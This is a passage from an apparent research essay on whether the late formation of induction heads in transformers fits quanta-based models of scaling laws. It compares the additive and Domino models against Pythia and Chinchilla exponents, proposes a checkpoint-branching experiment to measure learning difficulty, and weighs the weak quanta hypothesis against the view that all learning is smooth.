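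This changes how quickly the loss should fall during training. The additive model gives an exponent of α/(α+1), and the Domino model gives α, the same exponent as for network size. In parity experiments with different settings of the Adam optimiser, the best-performing networks had exponents between the two predictions. The evidence from language models is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite a reanalysis of DeepMind's Chinchilla models that found similar exponents for size (0.34) and training (0.37), as the Domino model predicts. But in the Pythia models, the loss falls more slowly over training than either model predicts, and the additive model is closer.

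Unequal difficulty can close this gap. Minniti and colleagues show that if the k-th quantum needs a number of examples proportional to k^δ, the exponent for training becomes α/(1 + α + δ). A δ of about 0.3 to 1.2 reproduces the Pythia measurements. A positive δ means that rarer skills are harder to learn, which is plausible, but only the measured exponents fix its value. Induction would also be an exception, since it would have to be both very common and unusually hard.

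### What the amendments imply for induction

The rule of Minniti and colleagues fits induction best if the previous-token head is a prerequisite. Without that head, the induction circuit is far from complete and receives little useful gradient, so κ is high. Smeared keys supply information about the previous token, which lowers κ without changing p, so induction should form earlier, as it did. In an ordinary one-layer transformer, κ is effectively infinite because the network can't build the circuit.

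High complexity could also explain why induction forms late despite its wide use. Under the additive model, if induction is the first quantum, the time it forms implies that a fully trained Pythia model has at most about 83 quanta. For the model to have 10,000 quanta, induction would have to be about 180 times as hard to learn as the 10,000th. The toy model produces a factor of similar size, since learning three missing parts takes 140 times as long as learning one. But that factor depends heavily on the starting values, so the toy model shows only that the explanation is possible.

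The previous-token head is also a weaker prerequisite for induction than the small parities were for the large one. The parity networks failed to learn the large parity unless the data rewarded the small ones separately. But Nanda's small transformer formed the induction circuit from random tokens, where the previous token was useless by itself. Induction evidently doesn't need a separate reward for each part, although ordinary text may provide one and so help the circuit form faster.

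The rule does not account for other findings about induction. It describes gradients averaged over all the data, so it omits batch size, which strongly affects when induction heads form. It also assumes that tokens where the skill is not used exert no systematic push, which is false for copying. If the token that followed last time has a predicted probability q and is correct a fraction R of the time, the average push towards copying it is R(1 − q) − (1 − R)q = R − q.

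With a q of 0.05, the push is 0.85 at a reliability of 0.9 and 0.05 at a reliability of 0.1. Unreliable repetition thus makes induction much harder to learn, in line with the experiments on artificial text. But the signal is the push multiplied by the repetition frequency, which gives 0.085 for the network with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, and 0.045 for the network with those values reversed. This roughly twofold difference in signal suggests a similar difference in learning time, yet the first network formed strong induction heads and the second formed none.

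The Domino model instead attributes the late date to competition, with induction having to wait while the network learns more common patterns, such as which tokens are frequent overall. This raises the count of quanta only slightly. If induction is the first quantum and takes 2.5 billion tokens, a Pythia model trained on 300 billion learns 120 quanta instead of 83. The model also has no term for difficulty, so it doesn't explain why smeared keys changed the date. It requires each skill to be far more common than the next, but the Pythia exponent makes the first quantum only about twice as common as the second. Competition may still contribute to the delay, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

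### Measuring difficulty before the date is known

Once induction heads have formed, a researcher can make the rule fit any observed date by choosing κ to match. The rule explains the date only if κ is measured separately. This objection applies only partly to the smeared-key result, because the rule predicts the direction of the shift without a value for κ, though it does not predict the size.

To measure κ, a researcher could save a checkpoint from an ordinary training run while the prefix-matching score is still flat, then train a copy of it on artificial text in which only repeated pairs are predictable. The share of tokens that complete a repeated pair, p₀, should be close to the 6 percent found in web text. If induction forms in the copy after T₀ steps, κ is p₀T₀. The researcher would then repeat the measurement on a network with smeared keys, using the same optimiser, batch size and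 constant learning rate.

Both networks would then continue training on the same ordinary text. Their use frequencies are equal, so p cancels out and the rule predicts

T(ordinary) / T(smeared) = κ(ordinary) / κ(smeared)

Here T is the number of further steps before induction forms on the ordinary text. Suppose the copy of the ordinary network takes 2,000 steps and the copy with smeared keys takes 400. If the ordinary network then needs 3,000 more steps on text, the smeared-key network should need about 600. These figures are invented, but the prediction has no adjustable constant. If the smeared-key network needed 2,400 steps instead, and repeated runs agreed, the result would refute the rule for induction. Formation times in earlier repeated runs varied by at most about 16 percent, so chance would not explain such a large difference.

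A defender could reply that the network acquired another prerequisite from the text it was trained on after the checkpoint. Branching from several successive checkpoints would test this. If the reply is right, κ should fall across those checkpoints before induction appears, and if κ stays the same, the reply fails.

### The weak quanta hypothesis and smooth learning

Michaud himself considers a more modest claim in his January 2026 essay, a "weak quanta hypothesis" in which networks learn only some skills discretely. He admits that no clean experiment could falsify the full hypothesis, in which everything a network learns comes in quanta.

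The amendments make the full hypothesis even more flexible, because its defenders can now assign high complexity to any skill the network learns late. Minniti and colleagues count a function as a single unit only if the network learns it in one coordinated change, so evidence that induction forms in two steps would show that it is two quanta, not that the theory is wrong. Particular versions can still fail, as the additive model does on 16-bit parity, but these failures don't refute the general idea.

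The weak hypothesis, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy, because a single discrete skill is enough to make it true. Induction may already be that skill if "discrete" means only that the network's performance changes quickly. The weak hypothesis also doesn't explain scaling laws by itself. If a network learns much of what it knows gradually, something else has to explain why that part of the loss also follows a power law.

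The weak hypothesis would be informative only if it identified in advance which skills are discrete. One possible criterion is that a discrete skill has several parts that help only in combination. This fits the experiments of Singh and colleagues, in which the jump largely disappeared when the model had only one part of the circuit left to learn. But under this criterion, a skill appears suddenly because its parts interact, which is a poor reason to call it indivisible.

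A rival view is that all learning is smooth. Training changes the weights by a small amount at each step, and a jump is a period in which the changes reinforce one another. On this view, induction passes through every intermediate strength, and its parts interact to make it form quickly. The view doesn't require the bump to be an artefact of measurement, which the shape of the loss curve rules out. Its proponents do have to explain why the networks trained on artificial text ended up with either strong induction heads or none. The S-shaped curves of the solvable models suggest an answer, since few networks would stop on the steep part.

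A defender of the full hypothesis would see the intermediate strengths as a brief transition between lacking a quantum and having it. The full hypothesis also requires each prerequisite to be a quantum or part of one. Under the weak hypothesis, induction can be discrete even if the skills it builds on develop gradually.

The branching experiment could help decide between these views. If the previous-token head is a separate quantum that the network learns from ordinary text, the remaining difficulty of induction should drop suddenly when that head forms. If learning is smooth throughout, the remaining difficulty should decline gradually, even while the loss on repeated tokens hardly changes.
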